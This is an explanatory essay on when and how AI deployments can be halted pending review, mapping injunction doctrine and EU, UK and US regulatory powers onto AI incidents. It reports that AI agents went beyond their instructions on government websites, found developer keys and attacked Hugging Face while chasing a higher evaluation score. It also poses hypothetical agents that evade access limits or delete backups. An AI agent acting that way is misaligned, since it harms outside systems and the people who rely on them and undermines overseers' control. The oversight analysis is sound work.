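# Standards for pausing an AI deployment pending review, modeled on injunction law

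## What it means to halt an AI system before harm is proved

An interim halt is a temporary order or decision to stop or restrict an AI system during a fuller review. It usually follows an incident in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites or running code) does something nobody asked it to do. Finding out why takes weeks, so someone has to decide whether the system keeps running in the meantime, before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

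In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to halt an AI system before harm was proved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys to government data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. No nonpublic information seems to have leaked. Hours after disclosing the review, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had already paused once, in July, after its agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said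 the breach forced that pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Being "confident" is a loose standard because it doesn't specify how likely or how bad further trouble must be, or how much harm a pause may do before it stops being worthwhile. Courts have had to be more exact because they regularly order people to stop doing things that may turn out to be lawful.

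### Orders that come before judgment

The main tool is the preliminary injunction, a court order, made after hearing both sides, that binds a party until the case is decided. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) calls it unusual because the judge uses coercive power before finding that the defendant did anything wrong. The best justification is that some acts would leave the court with nothing useful to order at the end. If a defendant can publish a disputed trade secret during the suit, a final ban on publishing it is worthless. An earlier article, *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (Bray, 2025), describes the injunction as a "hold in place" order and criticizes federal courts for increasingly treating it as an early ruling on the merits, which the trial is meant to decide.

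When even a hearing would take too long, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as set out in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The judge may act without notice to the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can respond, and the requesting lawyer explains in writing why notice should not be required. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it for a like period for good cause, or for longer if the other side consents. The party that obtained it must pursue a preliminary injunction at the earliest possible hearing, or the judge must dissolve the order. An AI incident has similar stages. In the first hours, someone halts the system on little evidence, and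 in the following weeks the operator (the company that develops or runs the system and would be subject to the halt) has a chance to answer.

A stay pending appeal, like an injunction, can block an action before a court decides whether it is lawful. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), Jean Marc Nken sought to delay his removal from the United States while the courts considered his case. The Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs a person's conduct, whereas a stay suspends the order that gives someone the authority to act. Courts weigh much the same considerations for both. If a regulator orders an AI model offline, though, the operator may ask a court to stay that order. The operator, rather than the regulator, then has to show likely success and irreparable injury, and the model keeps running if the court grants the stay.

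None of these orders settles the dispute. *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) concerned Virginia drivers who had lost their licenses over unpaid court fines. They won a preliminary injunction in 2018, the state repealed the law in 2020, and the case ended without a trial. The Supreme Court held that they had not "prevailed" and so could not recover their lawyers' fees, because no court had conclusively decided their claim. Justice Barrett made the same point in a concurrence in a 2026 parental-rights case, writing that the word "likely" matters because it marks the assessment as preliminary (reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

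Justice Jackson objected in *Lackey* that some preliminary injunctions effectively resolve the case. This is a real concern for AI systems because a company may well replace a model before anyone finishes reviewing it, leaving the interim decision as the only one.

### The four-factor test and the Navy's sonar

The US test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). A party asking for a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

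1. It is likely to succeed on the merits.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not make good.
3. The balance of hardships between the parties (the "balance of equities", in the Court's phrase) tips in its favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

Lower courts disagree about whether a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on another.

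The case concerned the Navy's plan to hold 14 training exercises off southern California, using a type of sonar that it regarded as the only proven way to find quiet diesel-electric submarines. At least 37 species of marine mammals, including whales, live in those waters. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the National Environmental Policy Act required the Navy to prepare a full environmental impact statement before the exercises began.

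The evidence of harm was mixed. The Navy had trained there with sonar for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal. The plaintiffs replied that injuries to beaked whales might go unnoticed because the whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface. In March 2000, 17 marine mammals beached themselves in the Bahamas within hours of each other, and a joint report by the Commerce Department and the Navy identified Navy sonar as the most plausible source of their injuries (Narodick, 2009, *Winter v. National Resources Defense Council*).

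The trial judge first banned the sonar outright. The appeals court thought that too broad, so the judge let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them. One required it to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards (its own limit was 200), and the other required it to cut sonar power by 75% in certain water conditions. The lower courts reasoned that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough for an injunction because the plaintiffs had a strong legal case.

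The Supreme Court called the "possibility" of irreparable harm "too lenient" a standard for an injunction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that earlier cases had required likely harm, and that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing. There is also a practical reason to require more than a possibility. Almost any activity might do irreparable harm, so a court that acted on possibilities could stop nearly anything. An imaginative critic could probably describe a possible catastrophe for any capable AI model, and a rule that halted all of them would not help anyone choose between them.

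The word "likely" mattered less to the outcome of *Winter* than its later fame suggests. The trial judge had found irreparable harm to be a near certainty, which would meet the standard whether harm had to be "possible" or "likely." The Navy won because, in the majority's view, the danger of sending out a badly trained antisubmarine force plainly outweighed harm to an unknown number of animals. Brown and Fazio, two lawyers for environmental groups, stress that the Court never found the harm unlikely, and doubt that the change of wording matters much in practice. Their clients benefit from that reading, but the opinion supports them on the first point. The Court also did not define "likely." Narodick thinks Roberts may have meant more probable than not, but finds the opinion unclear on this.

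In *Winter*, Roberts found it relevant that the Navy was not conducting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". It had four decades of experience and a 293-page environmental assessment. An operator launching a new kind of AI agent has no comparable experience and may not have a comparable assessment. Roberts was explaining why missing information was not a serious harm in that case, so it would be a stretch to read the remark as a lower standard for new technology. Still, it weakens any argument that *Winter* requires a long record of injuries before a court may restrain something new.

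### From the courtroom to the AI system

The parts of a lawsuit have counterparts in an AI halt, and those counterparts depend on who decides whether to halt the system. In the table, "final review" means the trial, investigation or safety assessment that determines whether the system may run.

| | Court | Regulator | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A plaintiff, which may be a government | Agency staff or a complainant | A safety team, a manager or an outside evaluator |
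| Who bears the halt | The operator, as defendant | The operator | The company itself |
| The merits | Did the operator break the law? | Does the system breach the agency's rules? | Is the system safe enough to run? |
| Who decides | A judge | Agency officials | Executives or the board |
| Final review | Trial | Investigation | Internal safety assessment |

The last column, which describes both of OpenAI's pauses, differs from the others because the company held and judged the evidence, bore the losses from stopping and chose when to start again. A judge hears from an opponent with a strong incentive to find unfavorable facts, but a company reviewing itself has no such opponent unless it appoints one. A voluntary halt can still be useful, and is often the fastest kind, but it will lack the safeguards in Rule 65, such as written reasons, specific terms and a prompt hearing, unless the company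 adopts them.

It also matters what exactly stops. People talk of "pausing" an AI system as if that were one act, when it could be any of these:

- **A public release.** The operator keeps the model from customers. If it was going to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, this is very like the trade secret case, since nobody can reliably recall them afterwards. A model that runs only on the operator's own servers can be switched off later.
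- **An internal deployment.** The operator stops its own staff and automated systems from using the model. Outsiders may never have heard of it, but they are not necessarily safe from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were, as Axios reported, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Withholding a product from customers would not have stopped them.
- **An agent's permissions.** The agent goes on working without, say, internet access or the ability to post. The second sonar injunction had this form, with the activity continuing under conditions.
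- **A training run.** The operator stops making the next model. This may prevent a more dangerous system from existing, but by itself it does nothing about agents already at work.

A request to halt "the model" is incomplete unless it specifies which activity should stop. The incidents Condon described involved agents acting on live websites, while the announced pause covered training. There can be good reasons to pause training, for instance if the fault lies in how the company trains its agents, but those reasons have to be stated.

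### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who decides whether to halt an AI system before the final review can make two mistakes. A wrongful halt stops a system that the review would have allowed, and a wrongful continuation keeps a system running that the review would have stopped. Both depend on what the review would have concluded, so letting an agent run for a month without incident is still a wrongful continuation if a proper review would have shut it down. Likewise, a halt can be wrongful even if it was sensible given the evidence at the time.

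A full hearing can reveal that a court was wrong to grant a preliminary injunction. In *Sole v. Wyner*, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Lackey*, a plaintiff won a preliminary injunction after an abbreviated hearing and then lost after a full one. Bray expects such reversals because the early record is thin and the central issue can change as a case develops. Bray also notes that judges tend to stick to their first announced view of the merits, which makes errors harder to correct later. An executive who has told the public that an AI system is safe would presumably find it at least as hard to reverse that judgment.

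It is hard to tell how often interim decisions turn out wrong. In *Nken*, Justice Kennedy observed that no party had given the Court figures on how many stays judges granted, or on how those grants compared with eventual success. Errors would be even harder to count for AI halts, because a review abandoned halfway doesn't establish whether it was wrong to halt the system or to leave it running.

The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Bray would have the judge compare the losses from acting with the losses from not acting, counting only those that a final ruling could not repair and weighting them by their probability. The error-cost formula turns this kind of comparison into a threshold. A judge can also revisit the decision, since a preliminary injunction is easier to modify or dissolve than a final one. This limits the damage from a wrong first decision, provided somebody reviews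 it.

### Where the analogy is weak

A court can issue an injunction only if the plaintiff has a legal claim, however dangerous something looks, and the interim order has to suit the remedy that claim could lead to. In *Winter*, the plaintiffs claimed that the Navy had to prepare an impact statement for its sonar training, under a statute that requires a procedure, not a result. Roberts concluded that this claim gave no basis for stopping the training in a way that credibly threatened national security, even if the plaintiffs were right about the statement. The judge could declare the Navy's duty or order it to write the statement.

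Suppose a law obliges an operator to complete a risk assessment before launching an agent, and the operator skips it. A plaintiff with an excellent case might obtain an order to produce the assessment while the agent keeps running. Justice Ginsburg objected to this kind of remedy in her dissent. The Navy expected to finish its impact statement in January 2009, a month after the last exercise and too late to inform any of the exercises. The plaintiffs conceded at argument that the preliminary injunction was "the whole ball game". Ginsburg's objection seems stronger for a new AI system than for an old sonar, because the missing assessment may be most of what anyone would have known about the new system's danger.

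A safety review may have no legal claim behind it. OpenAI did not need anyone to allege a violation before it paused training. The merits of such a review are a prediction about how a system will behave, so the "likely to succeed on the merits" standard can't be applied until someone specifies what the reviewers must decide and which findings would keep the system off. A company can set those terms itself and halt its own system for any reason. A judge can't halt a system without a legal claim to rule on, however alarming the evidence, and a regulator can go only as far as its statute allows.

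## Finding the power to order a halt and the threshold it sets

Anyone seeking an official halt must find out who has the power to order one. The law that grants this power usually also sets the threshold for using it. Some statutes let an official act on a well-founded concern, while others require a finding that the operator has already broken a rule. Where no statute applies, the person seeking the halt needs an ordinary legal claim and, in a US federal court, must also satisfy the four-factor test for an injunction.

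Legislators wrote few of these powers with AI in mind, the main exception being those in the EU's AI Act. Other powers come from the EU's Digital Services Act (which covers large online platforms), its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Online Safety Act, and US statutes on unfair business practices, pesticides and waste. The pesticide and waste statutes don't cover AI systems, but a legislature drafting an AI power could copy their wording. In the table, a "prima facie" breach is one that the evidence establishes unless the operator rebuts it.

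| Power | Required showing | Treatment of costs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 (national authority, AI systems) | A breach of the Act that the operator failed to correct in time | EU product rules require proportionality | No maximum |
| AI Act, Article 93 (Commission, general-purpose models) | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Only through those words | None stated |
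| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) (Commission, general-purpose models) | Urgency from a risk of serious damage, and a prima facie breach | Not mentioned | None stated |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 (Commission, very large platforms and search engines) | Urgency from a risk of serious damage to users, and a prima facie breach | Not mentioned for the first order | A fixed period, renewable if necessary and appropriate |
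| GDPR, Article 58 (national data protection authority) | No separate threshold for a temporary ban on processing data | Proportionality | None stated |
| GDPR, Article 66 (same authority, urgent cases) | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights | Proportionality | Three months at most |
| Online Safety Act, interim service restriction order (court, at the regulator's request) | A likely breach, and a risk of harm too serious to wait for proof | The court considers the rights of those affected | Until a set date or a ruling on the full order |
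| FTC Act, section 13(b) (court, at the agency's request) | Public interest, considering the likelihood of ultimate success | "Weighing the equities" | Until the agency's own case ends |
| US pesticide statute (Environmental Protection Agency) | Unreasonable harm "likely" during the full proceeding | Part of the definition of "unreasonable" | Until the proceeding ends |
| US waste statute (same agency, by order or lawsuit) | Waste "may present" an imminent and substantial endangerment | Not mentioned | None stated |

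### AI systems under the AI Act

Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. It gives the power to order a halt to each country's market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it gives the operator at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the operator doesn't, the authority takes "provisional measures" to restrict or ban it. The measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the breach involves a practice that the Act prohibits outright.

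The word "provisional" in Article 79 can mislead readers used to injunctions. The authority imposes a provisional measure after it has evaluated the system and found a breach, and the measure is provisional only because other governments may still object. The lower standard, "sufficient reason", only triggers the evaluation. If an agent starts behaving dangerously, Article 79 gives nobody the power to stop it within days unless the authority finishes its evaluation very quickly and sets a very short deadline.

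As of December 2026, a national authority can also enforce little beyond the prohibitions and the transparency duties. Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page lists the grounds an authority may give for a measure: prohibited practices, failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, flaws in the technical standards, and breach of the transparency duties. In July 2026, however, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that left Article 79 unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless they significantly change the design.

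The same delay affects a faster route. Article 73, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a serious incident report. That duty concerns high-risk systems, so it will matter much more once the high-risk rules apply.

The Digital Omnibus also moved supervision of many of the best-known systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office now has sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

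Once the AI Office acts, it may have more freedom than Article 79 suggests. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can use them before formally opening an investigation. Those powers come partly from the EU's general rules on product safety (European Union, 2024). Under those rules, an authority must act if a product is "liable to compromise the health or safety of users", even if the product breaks no other rule, and it can keep the product off the market. "Liable to" means that the product could well cause harm, which is a lower threshold than likely harm.

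It's unclear whether the AI Office can rely on that trigger. The Digital Omnibus gives it the measures listed in the product rules but doesn't expressly include the "liable to compromise" clause that precedes the list. Under the preamble, the office also should not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. And it must send the operator preliminary findings before it formally decides that a system breaches the Act. An operator facing a halt would surely raise all three points, so the AI Office would have a stronger case for a halt if it could also identify a breach.

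### General-purpose models and the new interim order

The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other products. Article 90 lets a scientific panel alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. An alert can lead to an evaluation but does not by itself halt a deployment.

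Article 93 contains the power to restrict a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk where its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning a risk with large-scale effects across the EU. It may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the text requires only that this much more drastic request be "necessary and appropriate". The drafters may have assumed that nobody would request a withdrawal without first establishing a serious concern, and a provider would certainly argue that they did.

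A provider that refuses a "request" risks a fine. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion. He describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation to expand its supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue isn't enough. Starting with dialogue may work well for an incomplete risk assessment, but it's less suitable when an agent is attacking someone's servers.

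The closest European equivalent to a preliminary injunction against an AI model is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules for enforcing the Act. It took effect on August 10, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page notes. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It needs three things:

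- a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers
- urgency because of that risk
- a prima facie finding that the provider has breached the Act.

This is very close to Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, and it requires much less of the regulator than Article 79 does, because a prima facie case doesn't need a finished evaluation. The Commission must also show a *risk* of serious damage, which is a lower standard than in *Winter*, where a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely. But the Commission can't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider has complied with the Act, however urgent the danger.

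Article 5(3) sets no time limit on the order, which could cause trouble. An order under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, must last for a specified period, so the Commission has to reconsider the question if it wants to renew. The general EU principle of proportionality would still give a provider some basis for objecting to an endless "interim" order under Article 5(3).

The legal basis for the Commission's interim power over AI models is also open to challenge. The Parliament and the Council of member states wrote the equivalent power into the Digital Services Act itself. For AI models, the Commission wrote it into implementing rules, relying on two provisions of the AI Act that concern arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Under EU law, implementing rules may fill in a statute's details but may not add essential elements. The power to keep a model off a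 market of some 450 million people before any formal proceedings looks more than procedural. Article 101 of the AI Act also doesn't list ignoring an interim order as grounds for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the underlying breach. A well-funded provider would have good reason to challenge the first order. The Commission might answer that Article 93 already allows it to request a withdrawal, so the new order adds little except speed.

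### Powers over data and online services

A data protection authority can sometimes stop an AI system faster than an AI regulator can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data. A chatbot can hardly run without processing its users' data, so a ban on processing can amount to a ban on the chatbot. Italy's authority has used the power this way. Article 58 sets no minimum probability of harm, but the authority must keep the measure proportionate, and its decision can be challenged in court.

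Article 66 lets a national authority act without first coordinating with other countries' authorities in exceptional circumstances, if it considers that people's rights need urgent protection. It doesn't need to prove a breach first, but the measure covers only its own territory and expires after at most three months. Pairing a low threshold with an expiry date is sensible, because the expiry date limits the harm a wrongful halt can do.

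The GDPR route is limited because it applies only to personal data. An authority could use it against a companion chatbot that collects children's conversations, but would have much more difficulty using it against a model that helps someone design a pathogen, where the danger is unrelated to whose data the operator processes.

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom can apply to a court for an interim service restriction order under the Online Safety Act. The Act sets separate tests for two uncertainties that phrases like "prima facie" tend to combine. It must be *likely* that the provider is breaching a duty, and the risk must be high and severe enough that waiting to establish the breach would be inappropriate. The order requires other companies, such as payment or advertising firms, to withdraw their services from the provider, but doesn't require the provider itself to stop. A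 related interim order can require internet providers or app stores to block access. These powers are useful against a foreign operator that ignores British courts. But the Act applies only to certain kinds of online service, and is unlikely to cover an agent working inside a company's own systems.

### Why "may present" is a lower bar than "likely"

The US pesticide statute lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend a product to prevent an "imminent hazard" during the slower proceeding that decides whether to cancel its registration. Apart from a separate clause on endangered species, the statute defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which continued use during that proceeding "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". To decide whether effects are unreasonable, the EPA must take into account the pesticide's economic, social and environmental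 costs and benefits, so it has to consider what farmers would lose before it can find an imminent hazard.

The timing in this definition would suit AI well. It counts only harm during the review, so a pesticide that might do great damage over 20 years but very little in the next 18 months doesn't qualify. Someone deciding whether to halt an AI agent for a six-week review should likewise consider the harm it might do in those six weeks, and anything it might do in that time that couldn't be undone.

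Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the EPA needs evidence that someone's handling of waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The 1976 wording was "is presenting", which Congress loosened in 1980. "May present" is a lower bar than "likely". An endangerment is a threat of harm, so the agency doesn't have to show that anyone will probably be hurt, and "may" means it doesn't have to be sure that the threat exists.

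Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that an agent has a fault that lets it evade its access limits. If it has the fault, they put the chance that it will seriously damage someone else's systems during the review at 20%. The overall probability of damage is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, so damage is unlikely. But a 20% chance of serious damage is a substantial danger, and a 30% chance that the danger exists is realistic. An AI statute with the waste law's wording could well support a halt.

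The wording still has limits. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court read "imminent" to require a threat that exists now, even if the injury comes later. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a federal appeals court required a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat. That standard is well above the bare "possibility" that the Supreme Court rejected in *Winter*. Congress had not written a standard for injunctions in that case, so the Court applied its own.

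### When an agency has to ask a court

Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), an agency that asks a federal court for an injunction can generally no longer expect the judge to defer to its expertise.

Starbucks employees who were trying to form a union invited a television crew into their store after hours. Axios' *Supreme Court gives Starbucks a win in union battle* (2024) reports that the company fired them for breaking store policy, and that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union disputes, sought an injunction reinstating them while their case went ahead. The lower courts granted it under a two-part test: there had to be reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, and an injunction had to be "just and proper", in the statute's words.

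The Supreme Court voted 8–1 against that approach. Skadden's *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2024) explains that judges must apply the *Winter* factors "absent a clear command from Congress", and that the Court did not consider "just and proper" such a command. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, courts had deferred to the Board's preliminary view of the facts and law, but at this stage that view is only a litigation position. If an AI regulator's engineers conclude after two weeks that a model is dangerous, the judge has to examine their evidence much as if a private plaintiff had brought it.

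Justice Jackson disagreed with part of the ruling, objecting that the Court took power from the expert agency Congress had created for such disputes. OnLabor's *It's Deja Vu at the Supreme Court*, a commentary sympathetic to workers, endorses her objection. It has some force for AI, since few judges can assess a model evaluation on their own. But the ruling leaves Congress free to choose a lower threshold if it does so clearly.

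It's harder to say which existing statutes are clear enough. Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act is a stronger candidate than most. It lets a judge grant the FTC an injunction if, "weighing the equities and considering the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", it would be in the public interest. This covers three of the four *Winter* factors but leaves out irreparable harm, which suggests that Congress wanted a different test. The US government took that view in its note for the OECD's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), citing court decisions holding that the FTC need not separately show irreparable harm.

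That note came two years before *Starbucks*, and parts of it now look vulnerable. The Justice Department can seek antitrust injunctions "as shall be deemed just in the premises", which is hardly clearer than "just and proper". The note cites a 1969 decision in which the court read Congress's failure to mention irreparable loss as intent to lighten the government's burden, but after *Starbucks* such silence is a reason to apply the ordinary test. The note also relies on decisions giving little weight to a defendant's private losses. That approach came from judges rather than the wording of section 13(b), so an AI company could argue that its losses deserve full consideration.

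*Starbucks* applies when an agency asks a court for an order. An agency that can issue the order itself, as the EPA can under both environmental statutes, doesn't have to persuade a judge first. The operator then bears the burden of winning a stay. For an AI regulator, having the power to issue orders itself could matter as much as the choice between "may" and "likely".

### California and New York

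California's SB 53, the best-known US state law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to order a model offline while the state reviews its safety.

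New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't provide such a power either. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have cured a violation only by stopping deployment. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law resembles California's and omits the ban. Bills in Congress would create stronger federal powers.

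State prosecutors can still use general business laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, and New York has a similar provision for repeated illegal acts. A prosecutor in California might argue that a developer that ignores its own published framework is acting unlawfully. If the developer promised in that framework not to run a model without certain safeguards, an order to keep the promise could amount to a halt. A vague framework would give the state very little to enforce.

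*Starbucks* doesn't bind state courts applying their own law, and California courts are more generous to public authorities. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court set the test for a government seeking to stop a violation of an ordinance that specifically provides for injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. One sentence authorizing injunctions would strengthen SB 53, because the state could then invoke the presumption directly.

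### Where only a general claim is left

The largest gap is AI that a company uses only internally. The strongest measures in Article 93 and in the Commission's new interim order apply to making a model available on the market, not to training it or testing it privately. The Commission might address some internal risks by requesting mitigation, but only after completing an evaluation that raised serious concern. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 pauses would have been easy to impose under these provisions, because one followed an attack by agents under evaluation and the other stopped training.

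In the United States the gap is wider, because no federal statute provides for halting a model during a safety review. The FTC can act only against practices that are unfair or deceptive, or that break another law it enforces. To be unfair, a practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that its benefits don't outweigh. Some AI incidents fit that description, but the FTC would have a much harder case against a lab whose agents endanger a power grid while its customers get exactly what they paid for.

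A plaintiff is then left with claims that apply to everybody, such as negligence or public nuisance. A company whose servers an agent had broken into could try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which allows victims to seek injunctions. It would have to address whether the operator *intended* the access, which is unclear when nobody there told the agent to break in. A plaintiff with a claim would still have to satisfy all four *Winter* factors, including that the plaintiff itself is likely to suffer irreparable harm. Someone an agent has attacked may be able to show this if the attacks are continuing. An outside evaluator who discovers a dangerous fault before it harms anyone will usually have no claim to bring, and can only take the evidence to the operator or an agency and hope that one of them acts.

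## Choosing between fixed requirements and a sliding scale

Someone with a legal claim against an operator still has to satisfy the four-factor test, and US judges disagree about how to combine the factors. The disagreement matters most when the case is uncertain but the possible harm is severe, as is often true in the weeks after an AI incident.

Federal courts combine the factors in three ways:

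- Under the sequential test, each factor is a separate requirement. A plaintiff who fails one loses, however strong the others are.
- Under the gateway test, the plaintiff must first show a good enough case on the merits and likely irreparable harm. Only then does the judge weigh the hardships and the public interest.
- Under a sliding scale, the judge weighs the factors together, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on another. The best-known version is the serious questions test, which accepts a substantial but unproved case if the hardships tip sharply towards the party asking.

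### How one agent fares under each test

Suppose an AI agent maintains servers for several hundred businesses. An outside evaluator finds signs that it sometimes deletes backups, and a six-week review begins. The agent has a 40% chance of failing the review. If it is faulty, there is an 80% chance that it will destroy records nobody can restore before the review ends. Halting it would disrupt customers fairly little, because they could go back to last year's version.

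Courts rarely put a number on "likely". If it means more than 50%, the request for a halt fails immediately under the sequential test because the agent will probably pass its review, and the judge never has to consider the lost records.

The gateway test gives the same result if the court sets the merits requirement at 50%, but not every court does. In *Reilly v. City of Harrisburg* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that a plaintiff's chances must be significantly better than negligible but needn't exceed half. A 40% chance meets that requirement, and the balancing then clearly favors a halt. It also satisfies the serious questions test, because the hardships tip so sharply in favor of a halt.

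The requirement of likely irreparable harm complicates this. In most lawsuits, the harm doesn't depend on who is right. A logging company will cut down the trees whether or not its permit is valid. But whether the server agent has the fault is unknown, and that fact largely settles both the merits and the harm. A judge might multiply the 40% chance that the agent is faulty by the 80% chance that a faulty agent would destroy records, and get 32%. The harm is then unlikely, and the agent keeps running even under the serious questions test. A judge who assumes, for this factor only, that the agent is faulty would put the chance of harm at 80%.

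The second approach is better because the merits factor already accounts for doubt about the fault, and the first approach counts that doubt again. The second approach has some precedent in a 2006 religious discrimination case against the Navy, in which the D.C. Circuit assumed that the Navy was breaking the law when the court considered irreparable harm. But that case concerned a constitutional right, not a technical failure, and an operator would point out that *Winter* requires likely harm and that 32% isn't likely.

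| Test | Is a 40% chance of failure enough on the merits? | Result if the judge puts the harm at 80% | Result if the judge puts it at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | No | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Gateway, merits requirement of 50% | No | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Gateway, Third Circuit's requirement | Yes | Halted | Keeps running |
| Serious questions test | Yes | Halted | Keeps running |
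| Sliding scale with no minimum probability of harm | Yes | Halted | Probably halted |

### The split after *Winter*

The majority in *Winter* did not discuss the sliding scale, and Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that she did not believe the Court had rejected it. The regional appeals courts, known as circuits, had to decide for themselves whether they could still use it.

The Seventh Circuit ruled first, in *Hoosier Energy v. John Hancock* (2009), a dispute between an insurer and an electric cooperative that said it faced bankruptcy. Judge Easterbrook wrote that the more net harm an injunction can prevent, the weaker the plaintiff's case on the merits can be. Net harm is the harm the injunction would prevent minus the harm it would cause the defendant. In 2020, the court raised the minimum, holding that a better-than-negligible chance of success is not enough.

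In the Second Circuit's *Citigroup Global Markets, Inc. v. VCG Special Opportunities Master Fund* (2010), a hedge fund wanted to take Citigroup's brokerage arm to arbitration over a credit derivative. The brokerage argued that the fund had not been its customer in that deal and asked a judge to stop the arbitration. The judge found serious questions about the merits, though not that the brokerage would probably win, and noted that an injunction would only freeze the arbitration, which the fund could resume later. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction and added that a plaintiff relying on serious questions carries a burden "no lighter" than usual, because the hardships must tip decidedly in its favor.

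The serious questions test adds a second way to obtain an injunction while keeping the ordinary one, so it can only increase the number of injunctions. Applied to AI, it would produce more wrongful halts and fewer wrongful continuations than a strict test.

The Second Circuit also listed three situations in which serious questions are not enough, and all three could arise with AI:

- The plaintiff wants to block government action taken in the public interest under a statute. An operator challenging a regulator's halt would therefore have to show that it will probably win.
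- The injunction would give the plaintiff everything it wants, and a later judgment couldn't undo the effects. A halt that outlasts a model's commercial life might qualify.
- The order would require the defendant to do something new, such as rebuild an agent's safeguards, when an ordinary injunction would only preserve the status quo. The plaintiff then needs a clear showing, or proof that refusal would cause extreme or very serious damage.

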